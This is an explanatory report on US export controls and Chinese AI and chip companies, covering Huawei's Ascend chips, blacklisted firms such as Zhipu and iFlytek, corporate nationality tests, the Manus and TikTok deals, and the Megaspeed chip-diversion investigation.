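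About a third of the year's chips still depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out in 2026. Stockpiled parts can also keep a company making an old design. Most of the Samsung memory does not fit the 950DT, so Huawei would probably continue making the older 910C to use it up.

The 910C also relied on computing dies from TSMC, and Huawei got around US controls to obtain many of them. SMIC is now taking over. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. But SMIC gets fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does. It is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip. TSMC takes about three for comparable chips. Large dies are more likely to contain a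 defect, which is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies about 40 per cent smaller than the 910C's.

#### The distance to Nvidia

Huawei's 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI puts 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's lower price narrows the gap. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are equal in memory speed per dollar. On these figures, a company that mainly needs to generate answers quickly might lose little by buying Huawei. In practice, Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of its chips' capacity.

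Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so they can work as one machine, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best, although using more, weaker chips requires more space and electricity.

### SenseTime and iFlytek

In October 2019 BIS listed a group of Chinese AI companies for their alleged part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The group included SenseTime, known for face recognition, and iFlytek, known for speech recognition. Three years later BIS tightened both listings to cover many foreign-made chips. The two companies have faced almost the same restrictions for seven years, with very different results.

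| | SenseTime | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2019 | 3.0 billion yuan | 10.1 billion yuan |
| Revenue in 2024 | 3.8 billion yuan | 23.3 billion yuan |
| Result in 2024 | Loss of 4.3 billion yuan | Profit of 560 million yuan |

BIS had listed only SenseTime's Beijing company, so the group's other companies could still buy many American products. In January 2022 SenseTime opened a computing centre in Shanghai that cost 5.6 billion yuan, and by April 2023 it said it had 27,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. These chips gave it a reserve of computing power as the controls tightened.

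SenseTime's larger adaptation was its move into generative AI, which brought in 2.4 billion yuan in 2024, almost two-thirds of its revenue. Its total revenue had fallen from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023 as Chinese cities cut spending on surveillance systems. The export controls probably raised its costs, but they don't explain why its Chinese public customers bought less.

An investment ban did more visible harm to SenseTime than the Entity List. The US Treasury banned Americans from investing in the company in December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

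iFlytek changed its supplier. In October 2023 it and Huawei launched a computing cluster built on Ascend chips, and in January 2024 iFlytek released Spark 3.5, a language model trained on it. Its sales kept growing, but its profit fell from 819 million yuan in 2019 to 560 million in 2024. Without one-off items, a category that includes some government grants, the 2024 profit was only 188 million. These figures are consistent with lasting costs that state money partly covers, though iFlytek was also spending heavily to compete in language models, as unlisted companies were.

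### Zhipu

BIS blacklisted Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, in January 2025. The company replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would "not significantly affect its business", according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Its sales support this. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $26 million, more than four times that of a year earlier.

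Computing power was the harder problem. In its December 2025 prospectus, Zhipu warned investors that it depended heavily on other companies' computing infrastructure. It had lost $408 million in 2024 on revenue of $43 million, and it planned to spend about 70 per cent of the money from its share sale on developing models. The prospectus figures do not show how much of the loss came from the blacklisting. Nobody in China could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, so the blacklisting mainly deprived Zhipu of the weaker chips that rivals not on the blacklist could sometimes still get.

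The Entity List restricts supplies to a company but not investment in it. Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026 and raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $560 million). Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it, called this the world's first stock-market listing of a large AI model developer. In July Zhipu set out to raise about $4 billion more at around 14 times the original share price (The Standard, *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*, 2026). It also planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai (Lee, *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*). Blacklisting did not put investors off. Some may have seen it as a sign that the company mattered to Beijing, but that effect can't be distinguished from general enthusiasm for AI in the share price.

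#### Which models use Huawei chips

In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion weights that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. GLM-5, the language model Zhipu released a month later, has 744 billion weights. Training a model of that size is much harder because it requires many more chips, all closely linked.

Zhipu makes a narrower claim for its GLM language models. In its annual results of March 2026, Knowledge Atlas (Zhipu's legal name) said that the models run about as efficiently on domestic chips as on top foreign ones. This claim is about inference and does not identify the chips used to train the models.

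Zhipu attributes the efficiency to rewriting the small programs, called kernels, that carry out each operation on a chip. Its engineers fuse several kernels into one and move data while the chip is calculating, so the chip spends less time waiting. This is a plausible way to get more from a slower chip, but it takes skilled engineers, who have to repeat much of the work for each new type of chip.

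Buying Ascend chips is lawful in China, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain types could breach US export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary licences.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

These four companies can't show the average effect of listing, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. Comparing all listed companies with all unlisted ones doesn't solve this, because BIS does not choose companies at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that BIS was more likely to list companies with high productivity and large subsidies. In Albertson and colleagues' data, the average listed company had almost five times the revenue of the average unlisted one even before it was listed.

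Suppose a chip designer's sales grow by 20 per cent a year before it is blacklisted and by 12 per cent afterwards. Compared with a designer that was not blacklisted and still grows by 20 per cent, it has lost 8 percentage points of growth. A simpler but less fair comparison, with the average Chinese company growing by 5 per cent, would put the blacklisted designer 7 points ahead, as if blacklisting had helped.

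Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at listed companies) − (change at similar unlisted companies)

Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the listing. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the listing, but not whether they would have continued to. They can also match companies on size, industry or past patents, but BIS may have chosen a company because of secret military contracts, which researchers can't match on.

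Listing may also affect unlisted companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that after BIS targeted one of their customers, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists. Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones therefore understates the harm from listing, because the unlisted companies suffer too. If unlisted rivals take over a listed company's orders, the comparison overstates the harm.

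### What the studies found

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compared 149 blacklisted companies with similar ones that were not blacklisted, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Hayakawa and Yang matched manufacturers and technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges between 2015 and 2022. Cao and colleagues at the World Bank Group identified 182 blacklisted firms in a global patent database and compared them with firms that had similar patent records. Crosignani and colleagues tracked the suppliers of Chinese companies for three years before and after BIS put the Chinese companies on the Entity List or one of two related lists.

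*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted products China's armed forces might use, whichever Chinese company bought them. The paper compared companies that imported those products with companies that imported products the rule had narrowly left out.

| Study | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | Revenue | −58% |
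| | Staff | −33% |
| | Total assets | −36% |
| | Solvency | No clear change |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Research spending | No clear change |
| | Government subsidies | +23% |
| | Total assets | −6% |
| Cao and colleagues | Patent applications | −9.9% |
| | Patents adjusted for quality | −14.0% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | US supplier relationships ended | +70% to +76% |
| | New Chinese suppliers | +49% to +60% |
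| | Total number of suppliers | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues (2007 rule) | Research spending | +49.1% |
| | Patents | +41.3% |

#### Sales and survival

Revenue falls more than any other outcome in the table. Albertson and colleagues put the loss at 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five, though the five-year figure rests only on companies that BIS had listed before 2020. Export controls restrict what a company can buy, but the study suggests three ways they could also reduce what it sells. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid a risky supplier, or the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. The study does not establish which of these matters most.

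Most of these companies are much smaller than Huawei, whose revenue is over a thousand times their average. Huawei's recovery is therefore a poor guide to what happens to a typical blacklisted company.

The finding on solvency is less reassuring than it looks because the study included only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which leaves out any that collapsed sooner. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms had enough data. The surviving companies seem to have used up cash first and put off selling equipment or dismissing staff.

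#### Research and patents

The studies disagree most about innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that listing significantly raised patent applications and research among companies on the Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang), which covers 2010 to 2017, reports that innovation fell at first and in-house research increased later.

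Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure research effort. Several earlier studies divided research spending by total assets. If a company with assets of 1,000 million yuan spends 50 million on research, the ratio is 5 per cent. If its assets shrink to 940 million and its spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that shrinking assets explain the increases in the earlier studies, but their own result on assets disappears under a second statistical method.

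Foreign patent filings can understate how much a blacklisted company invents, because a company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file abroad. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that only about 1 per cent of the patents filed in China are also filed in the United States, so foreign filings are a poor guide to most Chinese inventions. Cao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting each invention once, wherever its owner first filed it.

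They also best explain why the effect varies. Among companies that were already filing patents, innovation fell only at those that had worked with American inventors. It fell less at companies with large patent portfolios. Listing therefore appears to hurt innovation mainly by cutting companies off from people and knowledge, which a stockpile of parts cannot replace.

The large gains that followed the 2007 rule are hard to generalize to companies like Zhipu. A company that loses access to one product can concentrate its research on replacing it, but a listed company loses access to many products at once and may also lose some of its customers and research partners.

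### Faster substitution or hidden costs

Some people conclude from this record that blacklisting speeds up China's development of its own technology, because it gives Chinese suppliers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Others conclude that it does lasting damage, which state support hides.

If substitution is working, blacklisted companies should switch to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers should improve, and the blacklisted companies' sales should eventually recover. The evidence for the switch is strong. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese share of a blacklisted company's suppliers rose by about 35 per cent, while the American share fell by 25 to 28 per cent. Suppliers in countries allied with the United States earned 14 to 17 per cent more revenue than otherwise expected. The American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, which may have made it harder for them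 to pay for research.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese suppliers improve too. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, but a fall in the fields that use the sanctioned technology. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that state-owned companies led the gains among suppliers and competitors. However, the blacklisted companies' own sales do not recover on average within five years, which counts against the more optimistic readings of this evidence.

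If the hidden-cost view is right, subsidies should rise and companies should survive while their business shrinks. The 23 per cent increase in subsidies fits this view, and it was clearest among companies whose licence applications BIS presumes it will refuse. Companies with a chance of getting licences stockpiled instead. However, the increase in subsidies lasted only one year, which is too short to explain how companies survived for five. Published subsidy figures may miss cheap loans and public contracts, so total support could be higher.

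The two views are compatible if the costs and benefits fall on different companies. A blacklisted firm can lose sales for years while its new Chinese suppliers grow, and Beijing may consider that trade-off worthwhile. The studies support this combined view better than either view alone. But they cover few AI developers, and most of their data predate the chips and models of 2026.

For AI chips, it is also hard to say how much of the substitution is due to the Entity List. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to every company in China, listed or not, and Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before that. Huawei would probably have found many customers for its Ascend chips even if BIS had never listed iFlytek or Zhipu.

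Memory is a good test of how far substitution can go. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory to grow quickly, but Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, even if Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

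## Moving headquarters, selling units and splitting companies

Huawei, Zhipu and the other blacklisted companies stayed Chinese and found new suppliers. A company can instead try to change its legal nationality by registering in another country, moving its managers, selling shares or splitting in two. Whether this helps depends on how each rule defines a company's nationality.

### Four tests that disagree

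Rules on AI mostly use four tests: where a company is incorporated (registered as a legal entity), where it has its headquarters, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and who owns its shares.

Lantern is a hypothetical company that makes translation software. It is incorporated in Ireland, and its managers run it from Singapore. American funds own 60 per cent of its shares. A company in Shenzhen owns the other 40 per cent, in special shares that carry most of the votes.

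| Test | Lantern's nationality | Where the test matters |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Irish | Whose sanctions a company must itself obey |
| Headquarters | Singaporean | US chip controls |
| Ultimate parent | Chinese | US chip controls |
| Majority of shares | American | US Treasury blocking, the BIS affiliates rule, Anthropic's terms |

US chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access, depend on where a company's ultimate parent is based as well as where the company has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explain. Lantern would therefore count as Chinese, and suppliers would need a licence to send it advanced chips in Singapore or anywhere else. Lantern's lawyers could argue that a minority shareholder is not a parent, though the Shenzhen company's votes weaken that argument.

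The Treasury's test gives the opposite result. If the Treasury blocked the Shenzhen company, Lantern would not automatically be blocked too, because 40 per cent is less than half.

Some laws combine the tests. Under the 2024 law that forced the sale of TikTok's American business, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a foreign adversary controls a company if it is incorporated or headquartered in an adversary country such as China, if owners from such countries hold at least 20 per cent of it, or if one of them directs it. Lantern would fail on the 40 per cent stake alone. Moving the headquarters is not enough to escape a law like this, because a company has to pass every test.

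None of the four tests depends on where the engineers wrote the code or which passports the founders hold. Those ties matter more to the government of the country a company is trying to leave.

### The affiliates rule

An unlisted subsidiary can often buy what its listed parent cannot, unless it is a front for the parent. BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, modelled on the Treasury's 50 per cent test. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties (BIS, 2025).

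In an example from Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, listed company A owns 35 per cent of company C and listed company B owns 15 per cent. Together they own half, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, because the calculation starts afresh at each level, even though A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25 per cent. If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, the listed owners would hold 49 per cent, and the rule would no longer cover C or D.

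The rule is based on ownership share, regardless of control, so it would not cover Lantern even if BIS listed the Shenzhen company. It also extends a listing only to subsidiaries, so BIS's listing of SenseTime's Beijing company would not cover that company's parent. A large minority stake held by a listed company is still a warning sign that the seller must investigate, and a seller that knows a buyer has a listed owner but cannot determine that owner's share must get a licence.

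The rule was in force for about six weeks. The White House suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, although the suspension applies to every country (Thompson Hine, 2025). On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed an extension until 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing the talks with Beijing. A subsidiary of a listed company therefore has to plan its purchases around trade talks in which it has no part.

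### Anthropic's ownership policy

AI providers can set their own nationality tests. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it barred companies whose ownership subjects them to control from a country it does not serve, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no American AI company had done this before.

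Unlike the affiliates rule, the policy applies even if the owner is not on any list. As worded, it would cover Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by Geely of Hangzhou. But its ownership threshold is "more than" half, whereas BIS's is "at least" half. A joint venture split equally between a German and a Chinese company would therefore pass Anthropic's numerical test, though it could still fail the broader control test. Lantern would probably fail the control test because of the votes.

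Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, and the parent can pass those demands on to its subsidiaries. It also fears that these companies would copy its models through distillation. Both concerns are about who controls a company, and share of ownership is a rough proxy for control that a sales team can check.

### Yandex and Nebius

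Yandex, Russia's largest search company, had a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., whose shares traded on Nasdaq in New York. Dutch incorporation did not protect the parent, because about 95 per cent of its revenue came from the Russian business. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in June the EU sanctioned the founder, Arkady Volozh.

On 5 February 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion, to be paid in cash and the parent's own shares. The buyers were Russian investors, including Yandex managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. To get Moscow's consent, the parent had to sell for at least 50 per cent below market value, as Russia required of sellers from "unfriendly" countries.

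The sale closed in July 2024. The parent kept about 1,300 staff, an AI cloud business, a data centre in Finland, and ventures in data labelling, self-driving vehicles and online education. In August it renamed itself Nebius Group.

The sale removed the company's Russian operations, along with the Russian users and their data. Nebius kept its Dutch registration, most of its investors and many engineers who had learned their trade at Yandex in Russia. Western authorities and investors accepted the break with Russia. The EU lifted its sanctions on Volozh in March 2024, Nasdaq resumed trading in the company's shares in October, and Nvidia joined a $700 million investment in December. Nebius has since signed large contracts to supply computing power to Microsoft and Meta.

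### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, the company closed its China offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. Its parent company also reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

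The move changed where Manus was incorporated and headquartered. It also mattered for the company's access to models, because Manus relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude and Anthropic tightened its ownership policy weeks later. But the founders were still Chinese, and the company had developed its first product in China.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost at once, and in spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law". The deal may have complied with American and Singaporean law, but Beijing could still order its reversal because it had power over people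 and technology that had come from China.

Meta had owned Manus for months by then, so undoing the deal also meant separating their systems. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had put up a data firewall and told its staff to phase out Manus, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. The dispute over who could own Manus also affected its customers. On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since the day of the acquisition, more than seven months earlier, and they had until 23 August to back it up, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

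The founders had regained control by September, but ownership remained unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about Tencent becoming the largest shareholder. If Tencent took more than half the shares, Manus would again have a Chinese ultimate parent. Suppliers would then need licences to send it advanced chips, and Anthropic's policy would bar it from Claude, even with its headquarters still in Singapore.

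### TikTok

ByteDance split off part of its American business instead of leaving the country or selling everything. A 2024 law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, so with 200 million American users, a company that kept hosting the app risked a theoretical fine of $1 trillion. ByteDance therefore could not ignore the law.

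The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 per cent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 per cent and ByteDance itself holds 19.9 per cent, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). ByteDance's stake is just below the law's 20 per cent limit.

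The work is divided less clearly than the shares. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes the division of work, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) covers the licence.

| Function | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| American users' data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on US data |
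| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | TikTok's global business |

Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes how some American staff also stayed with a separate ByteDance-owned company. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the joint venture's seven-member, majority-American board.

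#### Does the split satisfy American law?

Besides limiting ByteDance's stake, the 2024 law requires the president to find that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" with the company, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that the licence probably exposes the joint venture to legal liability. The objection is serious because continuing updates from ByteDance would be hard to distinguish from cooperation, though a single handover of code might be compatible with the law. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening. In May, Senator Edward Markey, who also called the law rushed, complained that the joint venture had disclosed little about its safeguards (Markey, 2026).

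President Trump had approved the plan in an executive order of 25 September 2025. The law gives challengers 90 days to go to court. If that period began with the order, it ended on 24 December, four weeks before the deal closed.

An older law bans TikTok from federal employees' devices if the app comes from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance". In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake, so the ban no longer applied. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) argues that nobody would call an ordinary shareholder the owner of Meta, and that a minority holder cannot overturn the board's data policies. It also relies on the 20 per cent threshold in the 2024 law, but it treats a smaller stake as proof of no foreign control and leaves out the part of the definition that covers companies under a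 foreign owner's direction.

The opinion relies largely on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for its facts about independence and security. The White House budget office nevertheless withdrew its guidance on the ban in August, and *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) told agencies that TikTok "may be used on government devices". But one senator called the Justice Department's decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026), and a House committee plans to question the company on 15 December about Chinese influence (Kommersant, 2026, citing The Information).

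#### What Beijing kept

In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export, so ByteDance could not sell its algorithm outright without Beijing's approval. A White House official said both governments had finalised the January deal, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, points out that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

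### The price of permission to leave

In all three cases the country of origin could veto the deal, and its decision depended on what it stood to lose. Russia let Yandex's foreign shareholders leave once Russian investors had the search engine at half price or less. China accepted a TikTok deal in which ByteDance still owned the algorithm. It stopped the sale of Manus, which would have given an American competitor the whole team and product.

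Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Beijing did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore, so it may tolerate a headquarters move more readily than a foreign buyer. A company can also satisfy Washington without changing its owners, as the Emirati AI company G42 did by cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers.

The timing of the order is the worst part of the Manus case for a buyer, because it came months after Meta had taken over. A buyer of a company with Chinese founders or code can protect itself by making the purchase conditional on Beijing's written approval and keeping the two companies' data and software separate until that approval arrives. This delays the benefits of the merger but makes a forced separation much less damaging for customers.

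## Telling evasion from lawful adaptation

A company evades restrictions when it hides its existing owners or location from its suppliers, not when it openly changes them. Manus moved to Singapore openly, and ByteDance split off TikTok's American business under terms that two governments had examined. Both concealment and open change may get a company chips or models that the US government would rather it did not have.

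Evasion here means conduct with three elements:

1. *A rule that applies.* On the day of the transaction, a law or contract forbids it or requires a licence for it.
2. *Knowledge.* The person knows the facts that bring the transaction under the rule, or strongly suspects them and avoids finding out.
3. *Concealment or a false statement.* Someone hides or misstates one of those facts, such as the buyer, the destination or the use.

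A company can be legally liable without having engaged in evasion. BIS can fine it for mistakenly shipping a chip without the required licence, but a criminal conviction requires proof that it acted wilfully. Substitution that no rule forbids, such as getting more work out of fewer chips, is not evasion.

A case from November 2025 contains all three elements, if prosecutors can prove their allegations. The Department of Justice charged four men over exports of Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025. According to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025), the indictment describes a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, used as a front for shipping hundreds of chips through Malaysia. The men allegedly never applied for a licence.

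### Cases near the line

A developer in Hangzhou that rented Nvidia chips from an operator in Johor before 19 November 2026 usually broke no export rule, so it was not evading one. The narrow exception, which BIS had warned of in May 2025, was that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If the Johor operator promised its supplier that the chips would stay in Malaysia and then sent some to China, that was evasion, even if it rented out the rest legally.

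Buying through a reseller that asks no questions is harder to classify. Chips bound for China need a licence, and a reseller that strongly suspects they are going there has knowledge in the legal sense. But a buyer whom nobody questions has not lied. The shipping documents usually settle the matter, because they must name a recipient and a destination. If the reseller names a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, it has made a false statement, and a buyer who arranged this shares the blame. If it names the real buyer in Shenzhen and ships without a licence, it has knowingly broken the law but concealed nothing. Smugglers have little reason to name the real buyer, since a freight company or customs officer could then stop the shipment.

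A customer may also change hands after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 1,000 H100s and, a year later, sells 60 per cent of its shares to a company in Shanghai. The purchase was lawful and the chips have not moved, but the operator's suppliers now need a licence to send it more because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The operator could argue that the user of its existing chips is still the same Thai company. That argument is weak under the November rule if the chips are now used for the Shanghai owner, since 1,000 H100s exceed the rule's threshold. If the Shanghai company is on the Entity List, its listing does not automatically extend to the operator while BIS keeps the affiliates rule suspended.

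This involves concealment only if the shareholders agreed to the sale before the chips arrived and kept it from the supplier. An investigator would therefore want to know when the two sides first agreed, which may be long before the shares changed hands.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its current name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang), controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata.

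#### What the two departments have confirmed

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department set out the official chronology in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity through its monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

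The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without alleging that any had. They contrasted this with other cases, in which prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations. Reuters reported on 25 November, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that nobody had found Megaspeed in breach of the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

BIS put seven companies on the Entity List on 23 November, six days after the joint statement. They were Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS will, by default, refuse licences to supply them. Goods already on the way can still arrive until 23 December, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

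BIS based the listing on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion took place. BIS can list a company even if no diversion has occurred, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove that someone committed an offence.

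#### Alibaba's part

Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Company documents reviewed by Bloomberg show a prepayment of up to $474 million to Megaspeed alone in June 2024, according to Radar Digital. In return, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged its business as collateral.

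If these payments were for rental, export law generally allowed such arrangements until November 2026. But the servers were also collateral. If Megaspeed had defaulted and Apex had seized them, their new user would have had a Chinese ultimate parent, and the transfer would probably have needed a US licence. No public evidence suggests that this happened. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would use all legal avenues to challenge the listing (Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

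Press reports have also conflated Megaspeed's total purchases with the chips that may have been diverted. Two senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024. Bloomberg estimated $4.6 billion from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records. Both figures cover everything Megaspeed bought, including servers that may still be in Malaysia, lawfully rented to Alibaba.

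Singapore's investigation, which began in February 2025, bears most directly on concealment because it concerns possible false declarations in server purchases. It covers Megaspeed and six people linked to it. Singaporean authorities said they had not investigated Alice Huang for espionage. In October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence and cultivating Jensen Huang, with whom she had a close relationship. China denies that she is a spy. Even if the suspicion is correct, it would not show that any chip reached China.

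#### The questions in Congress

Much of the argument in Washington is about what officials and Nvidia knew, and what they did about it. One dispute is over why the Commerce inquiry stopped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report linking the halt to an intervention by Nvidia. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes it to a request from prosecutors. Both could be true, and the joint statement does not mention any contact with Nvidia's lawyers. Democrats on two House committees asked for the records by 1 December.

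Another allegation, made by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), is that Commerce Secretary Lutnick prevented an earlier listing of Megaspeed. They relied on press reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials blamed him, so the allegation depends on those reports being accurate. In their letter, they requested evidence and asked about the Nvidia shares held by Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm that Lutnick passed to his family in 2025.

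Republicans have questions too. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) explains why those letters matter. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company voluntarily. The absence of a letter helps Nvidia's defence for sales before May 2025. After the request for records that month, Nvidia at least knew investigators were interested in Megaspeed.

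Jensen Huang answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically by Megaspeed, according to Gregory Meeks, the foreign affairs committee's senior Democrat. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". He could not say what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. That is weak evidence that he knew of wrongdoing, but it leaves open whether Nvidia made any checks.

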